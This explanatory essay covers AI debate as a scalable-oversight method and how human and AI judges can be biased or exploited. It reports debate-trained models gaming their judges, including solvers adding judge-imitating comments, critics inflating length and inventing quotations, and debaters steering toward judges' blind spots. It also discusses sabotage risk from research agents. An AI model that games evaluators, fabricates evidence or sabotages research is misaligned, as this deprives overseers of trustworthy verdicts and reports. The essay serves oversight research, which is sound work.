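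AI debaters also start out very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Both debaters have the same skill, so AI debate won't necessarily mislead people. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, making the debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate. The skill becomes a problem when it helps the wrong side more, for example because the judge already wants that side to win.

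### Can an opponent prevent judge hacking?

The best evidence so far that it can comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the verdicts.

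In the ordinary version of this training, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which attacked the solution before the judge decided. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six favoured the solution, the model received a reward of 0.75 as solver and 0.25 as critic. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure what the model was learning.

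Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It had learned to add comments that imitated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver did not learn the same tricks.

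The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak only with the critic, which is more important because without an answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

The critic could hack the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, the judge favoured length, so the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms until it won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they stopped the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

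Instructions did little to change what the debaters learned. The standard prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because conceding reduced its reward. The same incentive could also override a harmful instruction. When told to give wrong answers, the solver learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, since correct solutions were an easier way to win. Telling debaters to be honest is therefore unlikely to be enough if the judge rewards something else.

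The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its responses to under 50 words. The critic then began to bluff, sometimes by inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the verdicts more reliable and brought accuracy almost back to the level of the stronger judge with a critic. This suggests an extra round could help judges who don't check much for themselves, provided they read it.

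Another test had less encouraging results. The researchers rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when that was its only task, but it was slow to learn how to convince the judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were noisy or hard to change. If critics get little reward for telling a judge the truth, they are more likely to learn other ways of winning.

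Results from other training experiments are mixed. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that debate training raised an AI judge's accuracy by four points, while training consultants produced no such gain. Kenton and colleagues describe a study by Wells and others in which debate training made solutions more accurate but also taught the critic to win with spurious objections. The models in that study had nearly mastered the problems before training, which may partly explain the difference. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that a model trained against its own verdicts, without a reference answer to check them, learned to exploit those verdicts.

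An opponent also has to know something that the judge doesn't. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debates without training the debaters and found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

All these training experiments used AI judges. An AI judge that overlooks a calculation error may change its verdict once a critic points the error out, but a person who doesn't want to be corrected may not. Nobody has trained debaters with such a person as the judge.

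### Why average accuracy can mislead

Even if a laboratory tests its judges on a sample of questions and finds that they are almost always right, it learns little about how they will do against a debater that can choose the question.

Suppose that judges would answer 10 of 1,000 short questions wrongly. A researcher who checks 20 of the questions at random has an 82% chance of finding no mistakes. But if a dishonest debater, by choosing its arguments carefully, can steer a debate to end on any one of 50 of these questions, there is a 40% chance that the judges are wrong about at least one of the 50. If the debater can reach 300 questions, the chance is 97%.

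The debater doesn't have to know in advance where the mistakes are. Over thousands of debates, arguments that end on those 10 questions will win more often than they should, and training will make such arguments more common. In the staff trip debate, the judges might know almost everything about travel but wrongly believe that passport offices miss every deadline. Red would learn to steer every dispute about Bali toward passports.

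An honest opponent can also steer the debate, so the 40% and 97% figures are upper limits on how often the dishonest debater would succeed. The actual rate depends on who controls the direction of the debate. If Blue can move the argument to flight prices, the judges' mistake about passports may not affect their decision.

Computer scientists distinguish average-case performance, on typical questions, from worst-case performance, on the questions an adversary would pick. Most debate experiments measure the average case, because the experimenters choose the questions and assign the answers. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their own work does too. They report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider worst-case performance crucial, where the worst case covers every claim a debater could steer the debate towards.

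### Tolerating errors in unknown places

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving proposes a debate protocol that would still work if a small fraction, ε, of human answers were wrong and nobody knew which. In the example above, ε is 1%, or 10 questions out of 1,000.

One debater, Alice, tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob has an unusual power. Before the debate, Bob chooses some questions to reject, and if the debate reaches one of them, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any other. The limit is that Bob can reject only a small share of questions. If R(x) = 1 means that Bob rejects question x, then

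Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε,

where x is a random question from the distribution on which the laboratory measures errors.

This helps when Alice's statement is false and she can win only by leading the debate to the judges' 10 wrong answers. Bob can reject exactly those questions and correct the answers, so Alice loses. A true statement can still win, but only if the case for it survives whichever 10 answers Bob overturns. Irving concludes that, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for the statement is robust to an ε-fraction of errors.

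The protocol's drawback is that some true statements will lose. Suppose Alice argues for Bali, and her case rests on the single fact that an expedited passport takes two weeks. Bob rejects that question and wins. Alice might add the passport office's published times and a colleague's recent experience, but Bob could overturn all three answers and still have seven rejections left. The protocol therefore works best for conclusions with many independent lines of support.

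Bob's choices could cover far too many questions to list. Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, much as in cross-examination. Whenever a question comes up, the laboratory asks Cliff whether to reject it, then resets Cliff. The laboratory can check that Cliff isn't rejecting too much by asking about random questions. Using Cliff makes Bob's choices consistent, but Cliff may need to think through much of the debate before it starts, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid that.

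A bigger difficulty is that the 1% error rate depends on which questions are counted. People may be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters might lead them to strange questions that almost never come up otherwise. If those questions all fall within the 1%, judges could be wrong about nearly every question that decides a debate. A laboratory can observe which questions trained debaters produce, but it still has to assume that people answer most of them correctly.

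Wei Dai, commenting on Irving's post, asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify, but many questions in real oversight have no known answers to compare with the judges'. Dai also doubted that robust arguments would exist for the questions that matter. He compared the human judge to an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop. If Alice and Bob are debating one program, the questions relevant to it are a tiny fraction of questions about all programs, so Bob can reject all of them and leave Alice with no help from the oracle.

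Irving answered the question about ε with two suggestions. In some cases, a laboratory can pay for better answers, for instance from a larger team of experts with more time, and estimate ε by comparing the judges' answers with those. This also requires knowing the distribution of questions, which he admits is hard. Otherwise, the laboratory can raise ε until the protocol stops making progress on useful work and then lower it a little, though Irving says this option "isn't amazing".

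Neither suggestion works well for errors caused by judges' motives. Experts with more time will misunderstand less, but if they share the judges' hopes for a safety scheme, comparing the judges' answers with theirs won't reveal that bias. The other suggestion finds the largest ε that the laboratory can tolerate, which could be much smaller than the share of questions that people get wrong.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued for a more complex theory of human error, because people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated. This is especially relevant to judge hacking. If a debater can wear judges down or flatter them, it can create new mistakes instead of having to find the 1% of questions they already get wrong.

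### What a safety case needs from its judges

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Their main worry is that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. To prevent this, the company would train the agent through debate and continue the training after deployment.

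The argument makes four main claims: that training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, that playing it well means giving correct answers nearly all the time, that the agent won't become much less accurate during deployment, and that the few remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.

The claim that debaters who play well give correct answers depends on human judges, and any model that stands in for them, making only limited systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues mention claims that exploit judges' biases or emotions as one source of such errors.

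If this claim is false, matters are worse when the first one is true. A debater that plays the game badly may miss a weakness in the judge, but one that has learned the best possible strategy will exploit it. The researchers similarly say that getting debaters to explore every rewarding strategy is much more useful when the reward can be trusted.

The claim about the remaining errors also depends on the judges. Suppose that the agent takes 1,000 actions before the next round of training, and that sabotage would require 50 bad ones. If 1% of its actions are bad, it takes about 10 bad actions, far too few for sabotage. If a bias shared by the judges allows 8% to be bad, it takes about 80, which is enough.

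As an extra safeguard, the agent's final research paper would have to pass several debates. If each judge accepts a false paper 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the paper will pass all three of three debates only 0.8% of the time. But if the judges accept it because they all want the result to be true, it will probably pass all three.

Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They suggest testing judges in areas with known answers, such as mathematics, but warn that the results may not carry over to areas where the answers are unknown. In those areas, a laboratory can check for familiar biases but may miss others. It is also unclear how much systematic error would be acceptable.

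They are more hopeful about debates on AI research, because they exclude questions that involve value judgments and because moral and emotional biases are probably less common in that field than elsewhere. But whether a safety method works is also a factual question, and the few people qualified to judge it may include the researchers who developed it.

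## How could an experiment measure and reduce these biases?

The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched needs judges who make few predictable errors. To find out whether its judges qualify, a laboratory must test them on debates where it already knows the right answer.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* frames the question for such a test as whether the winning debate strategy is honest for a given task and judge. The result could depend on the debaters' skill. If experimenters pick debaters at random, honesty may win only because nobody has practised lying, and better debaters might later learn to lie successfully.

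### Choosing the questions

Irving and Askell list nine criteria for a useful debate task. Six of them matter most for measuring bias:

- The experimenters know the true answer, since otherwise they can't score the verdict.
- The false answer is plausible. If it isn't, honesty wins however bad the judge is.
- The debaters know more than the judge. Otherwise it would be enough to ask the judge directly.
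- The judge can check some facts. Nobody can usefully judge a debate about a coin toss that only the debaters saw.
- There are no "tells", such as a nervous voice or the extra time a liar needs to invent a story. An AI might not have them.
- The question touches a known bias. This one is optional in their list, but essential here.

They also want tasks like those AI will eventually do, full proofs that are too long for one debater to write out, and enough questions and people for reliable statistics.

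These criteria conflict. Requiring a known answer favours easy questions, while requiring a plausible false answer favours hard ones. Experts who know enough to debate a realistic question may be poor liars. The worst conflict for this subject is between knowing the judges' biases and knowing the truth, because the questions that divide people most often have no agreed answer. Carro and colleagues gave this as a reason for choosing little-known science over politics. That gave them clear answers, but their judges held weaker beliefs than partisans do.

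Irving and Askell's simplest task avoids these conflicts, but it has no obvious connection to any bias. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge can't see. They argue about which animal it is and draw rectangles to show where an ear or a wall would be. At the end, each may reveal a single pixel, which is the only thing in the debate that cannot be a lie. An honest player can force the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller areas until one pixel settles the matter, and in informal play the honest player usually won. The right answer is certain and photographs are easy to find. But a judge can ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because describing a real dog is much easier than inventing a cat.

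### What AI debaters have changed

In 2019, AI systems could not debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play both the debaters and the judge. Michael and colleagues ran debates this way from February to August 2023. The debaters who were lying often took longer to write, so the judge saw neither debater's latest speech until both had finished, to keep the delay from revealing who was lying.

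Human debaters can make debate look safer than it is. If they lie badly because they are reluctant or unpracticed, the honest side wins for a reason that may not apply to a trained AI. Human debaters are also expensive, and a new task may need new ones.

AI debaters remove most of these problems. Carro and colleagues produced 200 debates with one model arguing both sides. Hundreds of judges can read the same debate while the experimenter changes only who will hear their verdicts. AI debaters also let experimenters test real cross-examination on human judges.

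But developers train AI debaters to be truthful, and Carro and colleagues worried that two of them might drift towards the same position in different words, so they required each debater to keep to a consistent line. Most experiments also instruct debaters but don't train them against the judges, so they can't show which strategy would win after training. A stricter test would train debaters on verdicts from the kind of judge it studies, and use the strange questions that Irving worries such debaters might steer towards.

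Experiments on motives still need human judges, because language models don't have jobs or friendships at risk. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, people also judged more accurately than language models under every protocol, though newer models may well have closed that gap.

### The UK research agenda

AISI's list of open problems for researchers, partly inspired by Irving and Askell, includes a group on systematic human error. For these problems, AISI assumes that a model knows more than the people rating it, and that its outputs have a real quality that someone could in principle discover. AISI asks, for example, whether to discount a judge's hesitant verdicts, or all the verdicts of a judge whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy. It also asks whether raters do better if they talk to each other before rating.

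It also asks whether judges should get more time to reflect, since slower judges produce less training data. In theory, people should decide both very easy and very hard questions quickly, because further thought changes little. AISI wants to know whether judges of AI outputs can tell which questions are worth more time. Another problem is how judges use weaker AI assistants, whose advice they might ignore or follow uncritically.

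AISI also recommends small human trials of debate and similar protocols to improve experimental design, since earlier trials at OpenAI exposed flaws in the rules of debate. It would like to see a human trial of prover-estimator debate, in which one side breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. The protocol is meant to avoid some obfuscated arguments, but AISI lists it as untested in practice.

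AISI also wants to know how small changes affect human judges. A protocol is stable if a slight change in its inputs doesn't drastically change its output, and AISI knows of no earlier work that tests this with people. The most obvious changes to try are to the text, such as rewording an argument, but an experimenter can also keep the text the same and change the judge's audience. This would test for "biased and context-sensitive judgement", one of five bottlenecks in human supervision listed by Voudouris and colleagues.

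### An illustrative experiment

The design below is an illustration, and nobody has run it. It measures loyalty and peer pressure separately.

The judges are 1,040 students from two rival universities. They take part in groups of five who already know one another and will meet again. A public scoreboard shows each university's points.

The questions come from 52 short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one copy of an AI model accuses the culprit and another accuses an innocent suspect. Both debaters have the whole story. Each judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote, which software checks against the original. Twenty judges read each debate, but judges in the same group all read different debates, so they can't help or copy one another.

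Each judge goes through the following steps:

1. The judge reads the question and states a probability that each suspect is guilty.
2. The judge tosses a coin to decide which debater will represent their university. If the judge later votes for that debater, the university gets a point.
3. The software randomly tells the judge who will learn the verdict. For half of the judges, only the researchers will see it, under a code number. For the other half, the experimenter will read it out to the rest of the group, with the judge's name and whether it won the university a point.
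4. The judge reads the debate alone and votes.
5. The judge states a final probability, which the researchers promise to keep confidential in both conditions.

Every judge earns $12 for half an hour. The software then randomly chooses whether to pay a further $2 for a correct vote or up to $2 for an accurate final probability, scored with a proper scoring rule. Because only one of them counts, a judge can't use one answer to hedge against the other being wrong. Points for the university don't add to the judge's pay.

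The main outcome is how often judges vote for their own university's debater. The coin gives them the honest debater half the time, so unbiased judges would vote for their own side in about 50% of debates, whether they were good at judging or bad at it. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Who learns the verdict | Votes for own side when it is right | Votes for own side when it is wrong | Average |
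| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers only | 71% | 41% | 56% |
| The judge's group | 80% | 50% | 65% |

The gap between 50% and 56% measures loyalty, since the coin gave these judges no honest reason to prefer their own side and none of their friends would know how they had voted. The gap between 56% and 65% measures peer pressure, since the two groups of judges have the same loyalties on average and differ only in who would see their votes.

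Overall accuracy alone would not have shown either effect, because judges averaged 65% whether they voted in private or in front of their group. Those who voted in private were right 71% of the time when the truth suited their university and 59% when it didn't. Those who voted in front of their group were right 80% of the time when the truth suited their university and 50%, no better than chance, when it didn't.

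*Can we trust the judge*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, suggests a method that suits this problem. Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how far they lean towards one answer. Let H be the share of judges who vote for their own side when it is right, and F the share who do so when it is wrong. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a negative c means a lean towards one's own side. In the table, d′ hardly changes between the two rows (0.78 and 0.84), but c goes from −0.16 to −0.42. If an audience also made judges read more carefully, that would show up as a clear rise in d′.

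The confidential probability shows what kind of pressure the audience exerts. A judge who votes for their own suspect, but privately gives that suspect a 30% chance of being guilty, is hiding their opinion. If the private probability has moved too, the audience has probably changed how the judge reads the debate. Letting judges vote secretly at the end would help those who hide their opinions. To prevent the audience from influencing how judges read the debate, a laboratory would have to promise secrecy before the debate began.

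The researchers should preregister the experiment, which means publishing their tests and their rules for excluding people before they collect any data. They would name two main tests:

- Among judges who vote in private, do more vote for debater A when A represents their own university than when B does?
- Across all judges, do more vote for their own side in front of their group than in private?

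The experimenters would label any analysis they had not preregistered as exploratory. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* preregistered one main test of all its manipulative styles together, which gave it a clear result even though no single style did.

The design has weaknesses. People feel less loyalty to a side chosen by coin toss than to a real cause, so a small effect here wouldn't show that the bias is small among judges who have spent years on a laboratory's safety scheme. Some judges won't believe that their private verdict is private. The design also doesn't measure the effect of wanting to look competent, but experimenters could test this by letting judges send the debaters questions, either anonymously or with their group listening, and counting how many they ask in each case.

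### How many judges?

The number of judges needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares voting a certain way in the two groups. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists.

An experiment could reasonably plan for an effect of 8.6 percentage points, the amount by which manipulative styles shifted verdicts in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. If 50% of judges vote for their own side in private and 58.6% do so in front of their group, the experiment needs about 520 judges in each condition, or 1,040 in all.

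Detecting loyalty takes fewer judges because the coin toss makes loyalty push the two groups of judges in opposite directions. If loyalty is worth 8.6 points, debater A gets 58.6% of the votes from judges whose university A represents and 41.4% from the others. Doubling the gap to 17.2 points cuts the number of judges needed to a quarter, so about 130 per group are enough. The study of manipulative styles benefited from the same method. With 520 judges voting in private, the illustrative experiment could detect a loyalty effect of about six points.

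The experimenter could also apply peer pressure in both directions by reading some verdicts to an audience from the judge's own university and others to an audience from the rival one. This would also need about 130 judges per group. But some people would enjoy defying a rival audience, and without a private condition nobody would know how the judges vote when no audience is listening.

Correcting for two main tests could raise the number of judges needed from 520 to about 630. Some people will also fail the attention checks. The study of manipulative styles kept 369 of 400 participants, and Carro and colleagues kept 507 of about 690. At those rates, an experimenter who wants 1,040 usable judges would need to recruit between 1,130 and 1,420.

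Judges who talk to each other are not independent, so the formula for a panel's effective votes also applies here. If groups of five discussed a debate before voting, and any two members' votes had a correlation of 0.2, the experiment would need 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many people, or about 940 judges in each condition instead of 520. Carro and colleagues avoided overstating their evidence by treating each chat room as a single unit. They added up the changes in each room, then checked how often a result as large would arise if each room's total were equally likely to be positive or negative. The peculiarities of a debate also affect everyone who judges it, even if the judges never meet, which is why the illustration uses 52 stories rather than four.

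Many existing studies are too small to find effects of this size. Carro and colleagues planned for a medium-sized effect and had 80 to 92 people in each of their single-judge conditions. With 90 per group, an experiment would detect an 8.6-point difference only about one time in five.

Showing that a remedy works takes more judges than showing that a bias exists. If a checklist cut judges' lean towards their own side from 8.6 points to 4.3, an experimenter would need about 2,100 judges with the checklist and 2,100 without it to detect the improvement. It therefore makes sense to start with remedies that might remove most of a bias, such as private voting, which the illustrative experiment tests directly.

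A checklist is still worth trying. The study that measured the 8.6 points suggests asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before they vote, as some proposals for courtrooms do. In that study, people who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. But nobody told them what to look at, so better judges may have noticed the evidence that mattered on their own.

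### Selecting and training judges

Irving and Askell point out that a laboratory building a debate system can train its judges and dismiss those who do badly, whereas most social science tries to describe ordinary behaviour.

Irving and Askell hope that research could find or train "superjudges" for debate. Their model is the Good Judgment Project, Philip Tetlock's research on predicting world events. Some amateurs in the project forecast better than their peers and many professionals, and stayed better for years, so they were not just lucky. Their skill came partly from particular habits of thought, and improved with practice and teamwork. Brief training in probability also improved ordinary forecasters, and the benefit remained one to two years later.

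The analogy with forecasting gives more reason for optimism about judges' skill than about their motives. Forecasters eventually get an indisputable result, such as who won an election, but someone who judges a debate on whether a safety scheme works may never find out if they were right. A person could also be very good at judging debates about detective stories and still favour their own department. Selection tests should therefore include questions where the correct answer is bad for the candidate's own side, and training should count as a success only if it also reduces bias on those questions.

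Irving and Askell leave open whether judging skill carries over from one subject to another. Knowledge often doesn't carry over, and they cite evidence that political experts may forecast worse than non-experts. Buhl and colleagues have the same worry about testing judges on mathematics.

They suggest several filters for finding good judges, such as comparing a person's verdicts with those of other judges, people who had more time, or experts. They also warn that a filter could bias the choice of judges. Suppose, for example, that 80 of 100 candidates are hopeful about safety schemes in general and 20 are doubtful. In each of ten test debates, each hopeful candidate has a 70% chance of voting "it works" and each doubtful one has a 40% chance. The majority says "it works" every time, and the laboratory keeps everyone who agreed with the majority at least seven times. About 65% of the hopeful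 candidates pass, but only 5% of the doubtful ones. Whichever group was right, the laboratory ends up with 52 hopeful judges and one doubtful judge, who agree with one another much more than the original hundred did.

Known answers are a safer standard than agreement if the correct answers in the test favour each camp equally often. If they favour the hopeful side in eight debates out of ten, the filter will again favour hopeful judges. The laboratory can also compare pass rates between camps. A large difference is a good reason to check the questions for bias, though it doesn't prove that the filter is unfair, since one camp may judge better.

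### Paid strangers and colleagues

Nearly all recent evidence from human judges of AI debate comes from people hired online for one short task. Irving and Askell thought that training an advanced system might take thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions to tens of millions of short interactions, or roughly a thousand per person. At 15 minutes per debate, as in the study of manipulative styles, a thousand debates would take one person more than six weeks of full-time work.

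Someone who has judged a thousand debates will know the debaters' usual tricks, but may also be bored and will have learned which verdicts cause trouble. Single-session studies therefore probably overestimate errors that come from not understanding the format and miss those that come from habit.

Strangers seem least representative of a laboratory's staff when an experiment measures loyalty and peer pressure. A crowd worker has no manager, no hope of promotion and no need to face colleagues after voting against their project. A laboratory can therefore learn very little about its own staff from an experiment that finds no peer pressure among strangers. The students in the illustrative experiment are a compromise, since they do have to face their friends, but they are only disagreeing about a detective story.

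Employees may also have more beliefs in common. Bowkis and colleagues warn that human researchers share biases, and that a safety assessment could be catastrophically flawed if it misjudges how correlated errors are, even if each piece of evidence is correct. Employees may also start with more faith in the AI because, as *Confirmation bias* points out, they are paid to evaluate it.

The 19 participants in the study by Michael et al. were more like colleagues than any crowd workers are, but their friends and employers didn't care about the answers to questions such as whether a character in a science-fiction story had lied.

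Comparisons may carry over to the workplace better than raw numbers do. Irving and Askell note that an experiment may not establish that a debate format finds the truth 90% of the time, but might establish that one format is reliably better than another. Similarly, a study of students could give a laboratory some reason to prefer private verdicts, even if the size of the effect turned out quite different among its own staff.

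A laboratory could also run the experiment on its own judges. Suppose it employs 20 people and adds five debates with known answers to each person's work every week for six months, producing 2,600 verdicts. For each debate, software would choose at random whether colleagues will see the verdict, and tell the judge beforehand. Each judge would vote under both conditions, so differences in skill between judges would largely cancel out. Even with 2,600 verdicts, the results would describe only those 20 people. The laboratory would have to stop the judges from comparing notes or learning to recognise the planted debates. It would also need an outsider to choose the questions and analyse the results, because the staff who would normally do so are the judges' colleagues.
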